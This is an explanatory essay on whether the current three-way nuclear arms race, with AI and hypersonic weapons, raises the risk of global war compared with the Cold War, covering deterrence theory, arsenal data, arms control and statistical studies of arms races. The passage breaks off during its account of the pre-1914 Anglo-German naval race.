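# Does a nuclear arms race with AI and hypersonic weapons make global war more likely than earlier arms races did?

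## What would make one arms race more dangerous than another?

An arms race is a contest in which rival states build up weapons unusually fast, each in response to the other. The best known is the nuclear competition between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War, which lasted from the late 1940s to 1991. The United States, Russia and China are now in another, expanding or renewing their nuclear forces while adding two newer technologies to them. Hypersonic weapons are missiles that manoeuvre within the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. Artificial intelligence (AI) is software whose military uses include sifting sensor data for signs of an attack and helping officers pick targets.

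Specialists disagree about how much new technologies matter. In *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Trinkunas and Lin expect them to give states more reasons to strike early in a crisis and more ways to misread each other. The historian Francis Gavin is skeptical, and argues in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (2026), an essay in the same collection, that what states want may matter more than what weapons they own.

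A global war is a war among several great powers, fought in more than one region, whether or not anyone uses nuclear weapons. Both world wars fit this definition. A war between two neighbours would not, even if a nuclear strike made it catastrophic. Wars between great powers, global or not, have become rare. According to Levy (2017), in *War and Peace*, there was about one per decade on average over the past five centuries, but only three in the twentieth century and arguably none since the Second World War.

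People often treat three questions about arms races as one, though the answers can differ: whether war has become more likely, whether it would be worse if it came, and whether the weapons caused the change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one kind of arsenal goes with a 1% yearly chance of a war that kills 10 million people, and another with a 0.1% chance of a war that kills 500 million. War is a tenth as likely with the second kind, but expected deaths are five times as high, at 500,000 a year compared with 100,000.

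Cause is the hardest of the three to establish, because weapons and politics change together. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013), James Fearon used the European record to test the idea that military advantages for the attacker cause wars, and he judged the support "decidedly mixed". One fact in the idea's favour was that the nuclear age has coincided with peace among the major powers. But much else changed after 1945, and the timing alone cannot establish which of those changes kept the peace.

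### Two countries with 200 missiles each

In a simple hypothetical case, two hostile countries, Red and Blue, each have 200 nuclear missiles in underground silos. Each can destroy the other's cities, and neither can stop a missile in flight. Red's leaders may want Blue's territory, but they don't attack because they would lose their own cities in the war. This is called deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it would gain.

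Deterrence is weak if Red can destroy Blue's missiles before they leave the ground, because Blue's threat is then empty. Blue's protection is its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. The economist Thomas Schelling set out much of the theory in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Schelling (1980) pointed out that counting weapons in peacetime is a poor guide to strength, because 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have only a 10% chance of surviving one.

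Counterforce is an attack on an enemy's nuclear weapons or on the systems that command them. Strategists have argued over it since the first atomic bombs, a history Michael Gerson traces in *Strategic Stability* (2013), a volume edited by Colby and Gerson. In 1946 Bernard Brodie treated the atomic bomb as a threat to cities and held that no victory was worth the retaliation. That same year, William Borden predicted a war between air bases in which each side would try to disarm the other by surprise. Schelling drew an odd conclusion that follows from combining the two views: a weapon gives its owner a reason to shoot first if it can destroy missiles, but not if it can only kill civilians.

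Schelling's arithmetic also shows why a bigger arsenal is not always more dangerous. Suppose Blue needs 100 surviving missiles to deter Red, and each Red missile has a 50% chance of destroying its target. If Blue has 200 missiles, Red can reduce them to about 100 by firing one missile at each, or 200 in all. If Blue has 400, Red must fire two at each, or 800 in all, and if Blue has 800, Red must fire three at each, or 2,400 in all. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with a 90% chance.

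| Blue's missiles | Red missiles needed at 50% | Red missiles needed at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | just over 200 | about 112 |
| 400 | just over 800 | about 334 |
| 800 | just over 2,400 | about 778 |

If each missile has a 50% chance of destroying a silo, a disarming attack gets harder as both sides build more missiles, because Red needs first as many as Blue, then twice as many, then three times as many. At 90%, Red needs fewer missiles than Blue has in every row of the table. So a race in numbers can make the balance more stable, while a race in accuracy makes it less stable. Schelling called this model greatly simplified. For instance, it assumes that Red cannot see which silos it has hit before firing again, and it leaves out submarines.

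Blue can respond in two broad ways. It can make its forces harder to destroy, as the United States did when it kept some bombers in the air and put missiles into hardened silos and submarines. Or it can adopt launch on warning, which means firing its missiles after sensors report an attack but before the warheads land. This saves the missiles from destruction, but a false alarm could lead Blue to start a nuclear war.

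### When fear is enough

Crisis stability is the condition in which no side gains by striking first, even when war looks likely. Schelling compared the danger of lacking it to a householder with a gun meeting an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because the other may be about to shoot in self-defence.

Schelling modeled how much suspicion two calculating governments, Red and Blue, can tolerate before attacking becomes the better choice. Each side scores 1 for peace, 0 if both attack at once, *h* for a successful surprise attack and −*h* for suffering one. Let *P* be the chance that Blue will attack without good reason, through madness, error or a hidden wish for war. Red's expected score is (1 − *P*) − *Ph* if it holds back and (1 − *P*)*h* if it attacks, so holding back is better only while *P* is below 1 − *h*.

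When *h* is 0.5, Red can tolerate up to a 50% chance that Blue will attack. If a new weapon raises *h* to 0.9, that limit falls to 10%, even if Blue's intentions haven't changed. This is the most exact form of the claim that weapons can cause a war. But when *P* is close to zero, a side that prefers peace has no reason to attack, even if attacking first would give it a large advantage.

Schelling was surprised to find that the two players either both held back or both attacked, without fear building gradually between them. A gradual spiral appeared only when he added an imperfect warning system, which could mistake a seagull for a bomber or the reverse. For a given budget, reducing one kind of error makes the other more common. A frightened government will accept more false alarms to miss fewer real attacks. Its rival then has more to fear and may do the same, so each side becomes more likely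 to attack by mistake.

In the narrow sense, strategic stability means crisis stability plus weak incentives to build up arms. James Acton, in a chapter of the volume by Colby and Gerson, reports that the American arms-control official Edward Warner also heard people use the term more broadly, for an absence of armed conflict between nuclear powers or even for peaceful and harmonious relations in general. In 1990 Washington and Moscow chose a narrow definition, which, as Troitskiy (2021) notes, did not commit them to avoiding every conflict. Two nuclear powers could be strategically stable in the narrow sense and still be fighting a conventional war with each other.

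### Routes to war

Leaders sometimes start or widen a war deliberately, knowing roughly what they are doing. This is the kind of war or escalation that deterrence can prevent.

Inadvertent escalation occurs when deliberate acts have an unforeseen effect on the enemy that makes a war wider or more violent. Suppose Red and Blue are fighting a conventional war, and Red bombs some radars to protect its aircraft. Blue also relies on those radars to warn it of nuclear attack, so its leaders conclude that one is coming. Something similar happened in Korea in 1950, though without nuclear weapons. China intervened after American leaders, who had dismissed that possibility, sent their forces north.

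The accidental route begins with an unintended event, such as a sensor fault or a navigation error. On 24 August 1940 a few German aircraft bombed London by mistake. Britain raided Berlin the next night, and that raid contributed to Germany's decision to bomb British cities systematically.

The remedies for deliberate attack, unintended escalation and accidents differ, and they can conflict. Threats will not stop an enemy that does not know it is about to cross a line, so it has to be told where the line is. Preventing accidents takes reliable equipment and time to check warnings. But a government that keeps its missiles ready to fire within minutes, to deter a deliberate attack, leaves itself less time to catch an error.

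Deliberate attacks also differ in motive. A state attacks pre-emptively when it believes an enemy attack is imminent, and preventively when it expects the balance of power to worsen. *Striking First* (2006), by the research organisation RAND, describes pre-emption as a wish to strike first rather than second, and prevention as a wish to fight sooner rather than later. Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 is the standard example of pre-emption. Germany had a preventive motive in 1914 because its leaders believed that Russia's industrial growth would soon make Russia too strong to beat.

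Nuclear theory devotes much attention to pre-emption, but it is very rare in practice. RAND called the 1967 war arguably the only unambiguous case in a century. Gavin goes further and finds little historical evidence that accidents, surprise attacks or inadvertent escalation, driven mainly by military considerations, have been the primary causes of modern wars. This is a serious objection to any theory that explains war mainly by the weapons involved. The objection is weaker for nuclear dangers, because most of the wars in that record began before any state could lose its main means of retaliation in half an hour.

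### A model with four terms

A simple formula puts these pieces together. The yearly probability of a global war is roughly

**D × w × g + f**

where

- **D** is the number of serious crises between great powers in a year;
- **w** is the chance that such a crisis turns into fighting;
- **g** is the chance that the fighting grows into a global war;
- **f** is the yearly chance of a global war from a false alarm or accident outside a crisis.

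A false alarm during a crisis belongs under w or g. A preventive attack in calm times doesn't fit the formula well, but is best counted as a crisis that turns into fighting at once. D × w × g is an expected number of wars, but when it is small, it nearly equals the probability of at least one war.

All the numbers below are invented. They show how the terms combine and estimate nothing about the real world.

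| Case | D | w | g | f | Yearly probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.6% |
| Fighting spreads more easily | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.001 | 1.1% |
| The same, with half as many crises | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.001 | 0.6% |
| Starting point, with ten times the accident risk | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 1.5% |

The starting case has one serious crisis every two years, with one crisis in twenty leading to fighting and one fight in five becoming global. If new weapons double g, the total rises from 0.6% to 1.1%. If better relations then halve the number of crises, the total returns to 0.6%. Comparing the probability of global war in two arms races therefore requires estimating every term, not just the effect of hypersonic missiles on g or of calmer diplomacy on the number of crises.

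Small differences in annual risk add up over time. Another RAND study defines first-strike stability as the likelihood that nobody launches a large nuclear first strike over some period, such as the next 100 years. If the annual risk of global war stayed constant for a century, a 0.6% risk would mean about a 45% chance of at least one such war, and a 1.1% risk would mean about 67%.

The formula's main fault is that it treats the four terms as separate. Weapons act most directly on g and f, and diplomacy on D and w, but a change in one term can change another. One such link is what strategists call the stability-instability paradox. When both sides feel sure that the other will not dare to use nuclear weapons, they may take more risks below that level, so g falls while D rises. If g halves from its starting value and D doubles, the total is again 0.6%. Trinkunas and Lin suggest that the war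 in Ukraine may be an example, with Russia invading and Western states arming Ukraine while both avoid nuclear escalation. Schelling's warning systems are another link. Governments that have been through several crises may set their alarms to go off more easily, in which case f rises with D.

The example of Red and Blue also assumes that there are only two nuclear powers. Sheena Chestnut Greitens observes in *The (Elusive) Search for Strategic Stability* (2026) that the idea of strategic stability developed around two superpowers, whereas nine countries now have nuclear weapons. If a third nuclear power, Green, is hostile to both Red and Blue, a crisis can start between any of three pairs of rivals instead of one. If Red then builds enough missiles to deter Blue and Green together, Blue sees more missiles than Red needs to deter Blue alone, and has to judge what the extra ones are for.

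## How does today's arms race differ from the Cold War's?

The world has far fewer nuclear weapons than it had during the Cold War. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, since updated) estimates that the total peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986 and had fallen to about 12,187 by the start of 2026. Armed forces could use about 9,745 of these. The rest, nearly all Russian or American, are retired and awaiting dismantlement.

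| Measure | Cold War | Present |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads in the world | about 70,300 (1986) | about 12,187 (January 2026) |
| Long-range warheads deployed | United States about 10,600, Soviet Union about 10,300 (1990) | United States about 1,670, Russia about 1,800, China about 34 |
| Main competitors | two | three |
| Fastest growth | United States, from 2,400 to 18,600 warheads in 1955–1960 | China, roughly doubled in five years to 620 |
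| Treaty limits on long-range forces | from 1972 | none since February 2026 |
| Inspections of nuclear forces | from 1988 | none |
| Leaders' hotlines | Washington–Moscow, from 1963 | Washington–Moscow and Washington–Beijing |

The deployed figures for 1990 are those Washington and Moscow declared under START, their first treaty to cut long-range forces. Its rules undercounted the weapons on bombers, so deployed forces have shrunk even more than the table suggests. But the number of warheads that crews could launch within minutes probably matters more than the total for the risk of an accidental war. There are still 2,100 to 2,200 of these warheads, nearly all Russian or American, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

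The Cold War race was also much faster. Between 1955 and 1960 the United States added about nine warheads a day. China, whose arsenal is growing faster than any other today, added about 20 in all of 2025.

The number of usable warheads worldwide rose in 2025 for the ninth year running, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). The increase was about 130, but part of it reflects better information. Russia accounts for 91 of those warheads in SIPRI's country table, and Kristensen and Korda attribute the Russian rise partly to a revised estimate. The American stockpile stayed at about 3,700. So far, only one of the three main competitors is racing to increase its number of warheads.

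That could change quickly, because both older powers have spare warheads for long-range weapons in storage, about 1,930 in the United States and about 810 in Russia. Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated their last nuclear treaty for the United States, told senators that Russia could quickly outpace the United States in putting stored warheads back on missiles. Building new missiles takes much longer. America's next land-based missile, the Sentinel, is at least four years late and about 81% over budget, and Russia's Sarmat is more than eight years late.

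### New technologies, then and now

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union competed in weapons technology as well as numbers. In November 1952 the United States tested the first hydrogen bomb, which was hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested a comparable design three years later. In August 1957 the Soviet Union flew the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and the American Atlas missile flew its full range in November 1958.

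Computers became part of the warning system at about the same time. In 1958 the US Air Force opened the first centre of SAGE, a network that combined radar reports of approaching bombers. In November 1960 the submarine USS *George Washington* went on patrol with 16 nuclear missiles that it could fire from under water. Military planners had to adapt to intercontinental missiles, computerised warning and missile submarines in little more than three years.

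In 1970 the United States deployed missiles with multiple warheads, each aimed at a separate target, and the Soviet Union followed in the mid-1970s. This made Schelling's arithmetic, which assumed each missile could destroy at most one silo, less reassuring. If each warhead has a 90% chance of destroying a silo, Red can cut Blue's 200 missiles to 100 by firing 12 missiles with ten warheads each, instead of about 112 with one each.

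The Soviet Union had missile defence interceptors around Moscow by the early 1970s, and the United States opened a site in North Dakota in 1975 but shut it within months. A 1972 treaty restricted such defences until the United States withdrew from it in 2002.

Today's hypersonic weapons are unevenly spread. Russia says it has armed two ICBM regiments with the Avangard, a nuclear-armed glider. It has also fielded the Zircon, a naval cruise missile that can carry a nuclear warhead, and has reportedly fired conventional versions at Ukraine. The Oreshnik, another Russian missile used in Ukraine, is often called hypersonic because of its speed, but it is a ballistic missile.

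Kristensen and Korda say China has the largest arsenal of hypersonic gliders, most of them for conventional use only. The best known is the DF-17, which China paraded in 2019. The United States has pursued only conventional versions. Its army gave a first unit the launchers for the Dark Eagle glider in 2021, but missed its 2023 target for supplying the missiles. France, India and North Korea are working on hypersonic missiles that could carry nuclear warheads.

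### China's build-up

In 2020 the Pentagon put China's stockpile of nuclear warheads in the low 200s. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate about 620 warheads and count roughly 350 new missile silos. China now has 475 ICBM launchers, more than either Russia or the United States.

However, not every launcher holds a working missile. The Pentagon believes that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields in its northern deserts, but Kristensen and colleagues found no sign of widespread loading in commercial satellite images. In early 2024, American intelligence reported that corruption had left some silos with lids that did not work properly. China also stores nearly all its warheads separately from its missiles.

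The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. To reach that number, China would have to add about 75 to 95 warheads a year, around four times the estimated pace in 2025. American forecasts of this kind have been badly wrong before, as in 1984, when the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994. China's new silos make the present forecast more believable, but the Pentagon has omitted its projection of 1,500 by 2035 from its last three annual reports.

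On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine fired a missile with a dummy warhead more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific. Kristensen and colleagues think it was a JL-2, an older type that cannot reach the continental United States from waters near China. The test therefore revealed little new about China's reach. The dispute afterwards was over how much warning China had given. Xinhua's *Chinese navy conducts test launch of strategic missile by submarine* (2026), the official Chinese account, called the launch routine and said China had told relevant countries in advance. The US State Department complained that it got only a few hours' warning and few details, as Frontado (2026) reported in *US says China gave only hours’ warning before Pacific submarine missile launch*. Washington and Moscow agreed in 1988 to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of such launches.

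A Chinese defence spokesman, quoted in the Global Times' *China's advance notification of submarine missile launch test shows openness, transparency* (2026), said that China is not in any arms race and keeps its forces at the minimum its security requires, but China has never said how large that minimum is.

### Why three is harder than two

Two rivals can settle on equal forces, which is roughly what Washington and Moscow negotiated over for much of the later Cold War. That doesn't work for three rivals if each worries about the other two acting together, because equal forces would leave each with less than the other two combined.

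In 2026, Russia has about 4,400 usable warheads and China 620, so the United States would need 5,020 to match them combined, or 1,320 more than it has. American planners might regard that as parity, but Russia would face a stockpile 14% larger than its own, and China one eight times as large as its own. If Russia then matched the United States and China together, it would need 5,640 warheads. The United States would need 6,260 to respond, and each later increase by either country would be 1,240 warheads, even if China built none.

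If three nuclear powers each want an arsenal at least as large as the other two combined, no stopping point exists. Call the arsenals *A*, *B* and *C*. If *A* ≥ *B* + *C* and *B* ≥ *A* + *C*, adding the two conditions gives 0 ≥ 2*C*, so two of the powers can both reach their target only if the third has no weapons.

A country does not have to outnumber its rivals combined to deter them. Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, made this point about the United States in 2023. A country that wants only to retaliate needs enough surviving weapons to hurt each rival badly, and the United States, Russia and China can all have that at once if their forces are hard to destroy.

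If American planners adopted a counterforce strategy against China and aimed two warheads at each of its 350 or so new silos, they would need 700 warheads, nearly half of the 1,550 that the last treaty with Russia allowed the United States to deploy. If the United States added 700 warheads for this purpose, Russia could not tell whether they were meant for China or for Russia.

Researchers disagree about how close the world is to this situation. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, writes of three nuclear "peers" and doubts that Cold War arms control can be adapted to them. Kristensen and colleagues find no evidence that China's expansion will bring it level with the United States. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) notes that even 1,000 Chinese warheads would be only about a quarter of either the American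 or the Russian stockpile. The second view fits these numbers better, but planners who already worry about 2030 may act before China catches up. According to SIPRI, advocates of nuclear weapons in the United States already cite China's new deployments as a reason to deploy more American warheads.

Missile defence makes it even harder for each country to calculate how many weapons it needs. In January 2025 President Trump announced what became the Golden Dome, a plan to greatly expand American air and missile defences at an estimated cost of $1.2 trillion. A defence that could stop 100 warheads would do little against a full Russian attack, but it might stop much of what China had left after an American first strike. China could build more missiles to restore its ability to retaliate, but Russia and the United States would then have to account for them in their own planning.

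On 2 March 2026 President Macron announced that France would also enlarge its stockpile of about 290 warheads. He linked the increase to the protection of other European countries, and France will no longer publish the size of its stockpile. Britain, France and China all had nuclear weapons during the Cold War, but China's arsenal has since become large enough to affect how the United States and Russia plan theirs.

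### Arms control after New START

New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. It capped deployed warheads at 1,550 and provided for 18 inspections a year and two data exchanges (Straight Arrow News, *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*). Much of this had stopped before the treaty ended. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but promised to respect the caps, and the Biden administration also kept to them, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

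The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. President Putin had offered to observe its main limits for another year, though the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that the offer came without verification. Trump called the offer a good idea but never formally replied. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, then told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits only while the United States did. Washington wanted a new agreement that also covered Chinese weapons, but Liang reported that China's disarmament ambassador refused to join such talks "at this stage" because he wanted the two larger nuclear powers to make cuts first.

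NTI, a non-profit group that works on nuclear risks, warns that without shared data each side may plan for the worst case. This is a serious concern because the missing data covers weapons that could return to service from storage. But the Cold War rivals had no treaty limits on their long-range forces until 1972 and no inspections of nuclear forces until 1988. In this respect the present is more like the 1950s and 1960s, which included the Berlin and Cuban crises, than the last years of the Cold War.

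Communications are better than they were during the Cold War. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. The Moscow Times (2026) reported that, hours after New START lapsed, the Pentagon announced that the two countries would restore a high-level military dialogue suspended in 2021. Washington and Beijing have hotlines too, but these help only when both sides use them. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

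The wider treaty system is also in trouble. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries gave up the right to nuclear weapons, and the recognised nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament. Its members hold a review conference about every five years. The one that closed on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed final document.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the first three-way meeting of its kind. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeated the 1985 formula of Reagan and Gorbachev that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They did not agree on any limits or set out steps toward them, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). More encouragingly, Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two make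 deep cuts first.

Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, was unimpressed. In its *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), he pointed out that the United States, Russia and China have held nuclear discussions with Britain and France since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. The day after the summit, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, saw no basis yet for formal disarmament talks, according to Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026). A narrower agreement may be easier. A week before the summit, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a report that the three were discussing a shared commitment to restrict AI in nuclear arsenals.

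### Is this a new nuclear age?

Paul Bracken, an emeritus professor at Yale, thinks the differences amount to a new era. Bracken (2026) predicts in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* that the next 15 years will be more dangerous, whatever policies governments choose and however current conflicts end. He gives three structural reasons: AI is linking new military technologies, nuclear weapons have returned to the centre of rivalry among large and smaller powers, and advanced technology has spread to countries that used to lack it.

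Bracken's most specific argument is that AI can now track mobile targets by combining images, satellite data, data from hacked phones and other sources. Aircraft carriers, submarines, leaders and many missiles survive by moving or hiding, and until recently no one could track them reliably. He compares this tracking to the phone apps that some car insurers offer, which use speed, location and habits to learn how a customer drives and can tell when a teenager is driving instead.

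If Bracken is right about missiles and submarines, the consequences are large, because hiding has been one of the main ways to protect a second-strike capability since 1960. But the insurance customer installs the app voluntarily for a discount, while a missile crew has every reason to stay silent, use decoys and change its routine. Bracken himself observes that each improvement in performance brings a countermeasure and that no advantage lasts very long, which suggests that neither those hiding weapons nor those looking for them will stay ahead.

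Kristensen and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of China. They judge that even a large nuclear power could not stop China from retaliating with at least some of its missiles, because the launchers can hide in tunnels spread across vast mountain areas. They also think China may be building new silos and warning satellites for the protection of being able to launch on warning, as the United States and Russia have long been ready to do.

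According to Perry World House, armed forces gain from a technology only after fitting it into their training and routines, so AI changes nuclear risk at the pace of military adoption rather than laboratory research. How far AI has already entered nuclear command is uncertain. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Kimball describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to add AI to their command systems. Kristensen and Korda, citing heavy secrecy, assume that AI is still used mainly for support work such as maintenance, training and routine monitoring.

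The case that today's arms race resembles the Cold War's is stronger for the weapons than for the politics. Missile submarines and multiple warheads changed the nuclear balance at least as much as anything fielded so far in the present race. But the Cold War offers no close precedent for China's large and growing arsenal at a time when no treaty limits the American and Russian ones. Bracken's forecast could still prove correct, but that depends mostly on whether AI makes hidden forces easy to find, and forces hidden in China's mountains are hard to find.

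## Have earlier arms races led to war?

Some arms races have ended in war, and scholars have two main theories about how arming affects that risk. According to the spiral theory, arming makes war more likely because it frightens the other side into arming too, while according to the deterrence theory, it makes war less likely because the other side would lose more by attacking.

The spiral theory developed after the First World War. Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, wrote in his memoirs that "great armaments lead inevitably to war", because each country's measures prompt others to take countermeasures. Mahnken, Maiolo and Stevenson (2016), in *Arms Races in International Politics*, describe this as an early version of what theorists later called the action-reaction model.

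The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson put the idea into equations. In a simplified version, each of two countries wants to spend 100 plus a fraction *k* of whatever the other spends. If *k* is 0.5, both budgets settle at 200, and if *k* is 0.8, they settle at 500. If *k* is 1 or more, they keep growing. The model explains why spending grows, but not why war starts. The spiral theory explains that by the kind of fear Schelling described, in which each government becomes more ready to believe that the other is about to attack.

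According to the deterrence theory, which draws on the 1930s, Germany, Italy and Japan went to war because Britain, France and the United States had armed too little and too late. In this theory, an arms race is a symptom of a political quarrel, and the real danger is that one side will drop out. Maiolo (2016), in *Arms Races and the Coming of the Second World War*, notes that the theories divided people politically during the Cold War. Those who feared a spiral wanted arms talks with the Soviet Union, while hardliners in the Reagan administration cited the 1930s to justify bigger military budgets.

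An arms build-up may also have no effect on whether countries go to war. Two countries that want the same province may build up their armies and then fight over it, but they might have fought anyway. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, urged researchers to test for this possibility and for indirect links, not just check whether arms races and wars occur together.

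### Counting disputes

*Arms Races and Escalation* (Wallace 1979) began the statistical argument in earnest, covering 99 serious disputes between major powers. For each dispute, Wallace fitted a smooth curve to each country's military spending, used the curves to estimate how fast spending was growing before the dispute, and multiplied the two growth rates. A high product counted as an arms race. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race by this measure, 23 ended in war, compared with 3 of the other 71.

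Critics pointed out that multiplying growth rates can make a one-sided build-up look like a race, since growth of 20% and 2% gives a product of 40, while growth of 6% on both sides gives only 36. Other researchers also could not reproduce the index, because Wallace never published it. The most serious objection was that Wallace had split the world wars into pairs of countries. In 1914 Germany and Austria-Hungary went to war with Russia, France and Britain, which makes six pairs but only one war. Wallace even included the Soviet Union's attack on Japan in 1945, when the Second World War was nearly over.

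Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, repeated the analysis for major-power disputes from 1816 to 1970, using a different index and different rules for counting disputes, and the link almost disappeared. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, then tested the competing indexes on the competing lists of disputes. Every combination produced a positive and statistically significant link. The table shows one of these tests, which applied Diehl's index to a longer list of major-power disputes.

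| Study | Wars after an arms race | Wars without one | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) | 19 |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) | 1.9 |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) | 3.2 |

The risk ratio is the first percentage divided by the second. In Diehl's table it is almost 2, but it is based on only 12 wars in 86 disputes. If arms races made no difference, about 1.8 of the 13 disputes that followed one would have ended in war, and Diehl found 3. Chance alone would produce 3 or more about a quarter of the time, and researchers usually call a result significant only if that probability is below 5%. If one of those three disputes had ended peacefully, the rates would have been 15% with an arms race and 12% without.

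That doesn't show that arms races are harmless, because Diehl's sample was too small to detect a doubling of the risk reliably. The same percentages in four times as many disputes would have been statistically significant. In Sample's table, 14 wars followed an arms race, compared with the 6.4 expected by chance. A gap that large would arise by chance about once in 3,000 tries.

This calculation treats each dispute as a separate event, which is wrong for pairs of countries that joined the same world war. But Sample found that leaving out the disputed world-war pairs changed the results little. She also found that many of the disputes that Wallace and Diehl had counted as peaceful endings to arms races were followed within five years by war between the same countries.

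A risk ratio of about 3 does not support Grey's claim that war follows "inevitably". In Sample's table, 39 of the 53 disputes that followed an arms race ended without war, and more than half of the wars broke out without a preceding arms race.

### The wars that never started

A study that looks only at countries already in a dispute can miss cases where deterrence worked, because deterrence has already failed once a dispute breaks out. In a made-up example, 100 pairs of hostile countries are in arms races and another 100 are not. The racing pairs are so wary of each other that only 10 get into a dispute, and 3 of them go to war. Among the other pairs, 50 get into a dispute and 5 go to war. A dispute is three times as likely to lead to war if the pair is in an arms race (30% compared with 10%), even though racing pairs are less likely to go to war overall (3% compared with 5%).

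Wallace, Diehl and Sample measured how arms races affect the chance that a crisis turns into fighting (w in the formula D × w × g + f). They could not tell whether arms races reduce the number of crises (D).

In *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005) dealt with this problem by identifying conventional arms races regardless of whether a dispute followed. They studied "strategic rivals", countries that regarded each other as threatening competitors, from 1816 to 1993. Arms races were associated with more disputes and more wars, the opposite of what the deterrence theory predicts. The result held when they modelled disputes and wars as separate steps, to allow for hostility that might cause both the arming and the fighting. This is the best statistical evidence against the deterrence theory, though no model can fully separate the effect of weapons from the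 effect of the hostility that led countries to buy them.

In *Just Part of the Game?* (2011), Rider, Findley and Diehl found that a mutual build-up is dangerous mainly between countries with a history of hostile confrontations. The United States has such a history with both Russia and China, so the finding offers little reassurance today.

The effect also depends on the countries involved and the period. *The Outcomes of Military Buildups* (Sample, 2002) extended the analysis to smaller countries. Mutual build-ups raised the chance of war in disputes between two major powers or two minor ones, but not between a major and a minor power. After the Second World War, however, they no longer raised the chance of war between major powers. Territorial disputes were much more likely to escalate than others under almost all conditions.

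### Does military spending prevent conflict?

In *Military Spending and War*, Benmelech and Monteiro (2025) used 75 years of data on 161 countries to test whether a country that raised its military spending, relative to its own average and to world trends, was more likely to be in an armed conflict that year or in any of the next 20 years.

They found no increase in the risk of conflict in the short run. In the long run, a 12% rise in spending, about the average yearly change, was associated with a risk about 0.6 percentage points lower, compared with an average risk of 26%. The true reduction may be larger, because governments often arm when they expect conflict, which makes spending look more dangerous than it is.

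This effect may not support deterrence, because it disappeared for conflicts between states. Most of the conflicts were civil wars or rebellions. Countries were fighting rebels or other non-state groups in 24% of the yearly observations and other states in only 3%.

Benmelech and Monteiro also looked at pairs of countries and again found no significant effect on direct fighting, though they had only 40 such conflicts. They did find an effect when they included indirect conflict, such as supporting the other country's enemies. By that measure, an 11% rise in a pair's combined military spending was associated with about a 5% lower risk of conflict ten years later. Their claim that military spending reduces conflict between states therefore depends on this broader definition of conflict.

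Some of their other results are less reassuring. In data up to 1997, higher military spending was associated with more conflict in the same year, but the link had weakened since the 1970s and was no longer statistically significant once they added later years. Over the long run, extra spending was associated with less conflict for democracies but slightly more for autocracies. Spending also made wars deadlier. A 12% rise in the combined military budgets of the countries fighting was associated with 1.8% more battle deaths a year.

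The study is better evidence about military budgets than about arms races, since a country can raise its budget without a rival doing the same. Barnum, Fariss and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring Arms* that missing values and measurement errors in military spending data threaten the validity of existing findings.

### The Anglo-German naval race

The years before 1914 are the classic test of both theories. In 1898 Germany began building a fleet under Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who wanted about two large warships for every three of Britain's. He reasoned that Britain would agree to share power rather than risk its overseas interests in a war with such a fleet. Tirpitz aimed to coerce Britain and was little influenced by fear of a British attack. In 1907 one of his advisers, Admiral Eduard Capelle, warned that building any faster would leave Germany with "the stigma of starting an arms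 race".

Britain outbuilt Germany. In 1906 it launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so powerful that it made all earlier ones obsolete, including about 50 large ships in Britain's own navy. Germany raised its building rate to three large ships a year in 1906 and four in 1908. According to *Strategy and Arms Races* (Echevarria, 2015), Germany ended up with 17 dreadnoughts to Britain's 29. That was 59% of the British total, short of the two-thirds Tirpitz wanted. Britain also allied with Japan in 1902 and settled its main quarrels with Russia in 1907, which freed more of its navy to face Germany.

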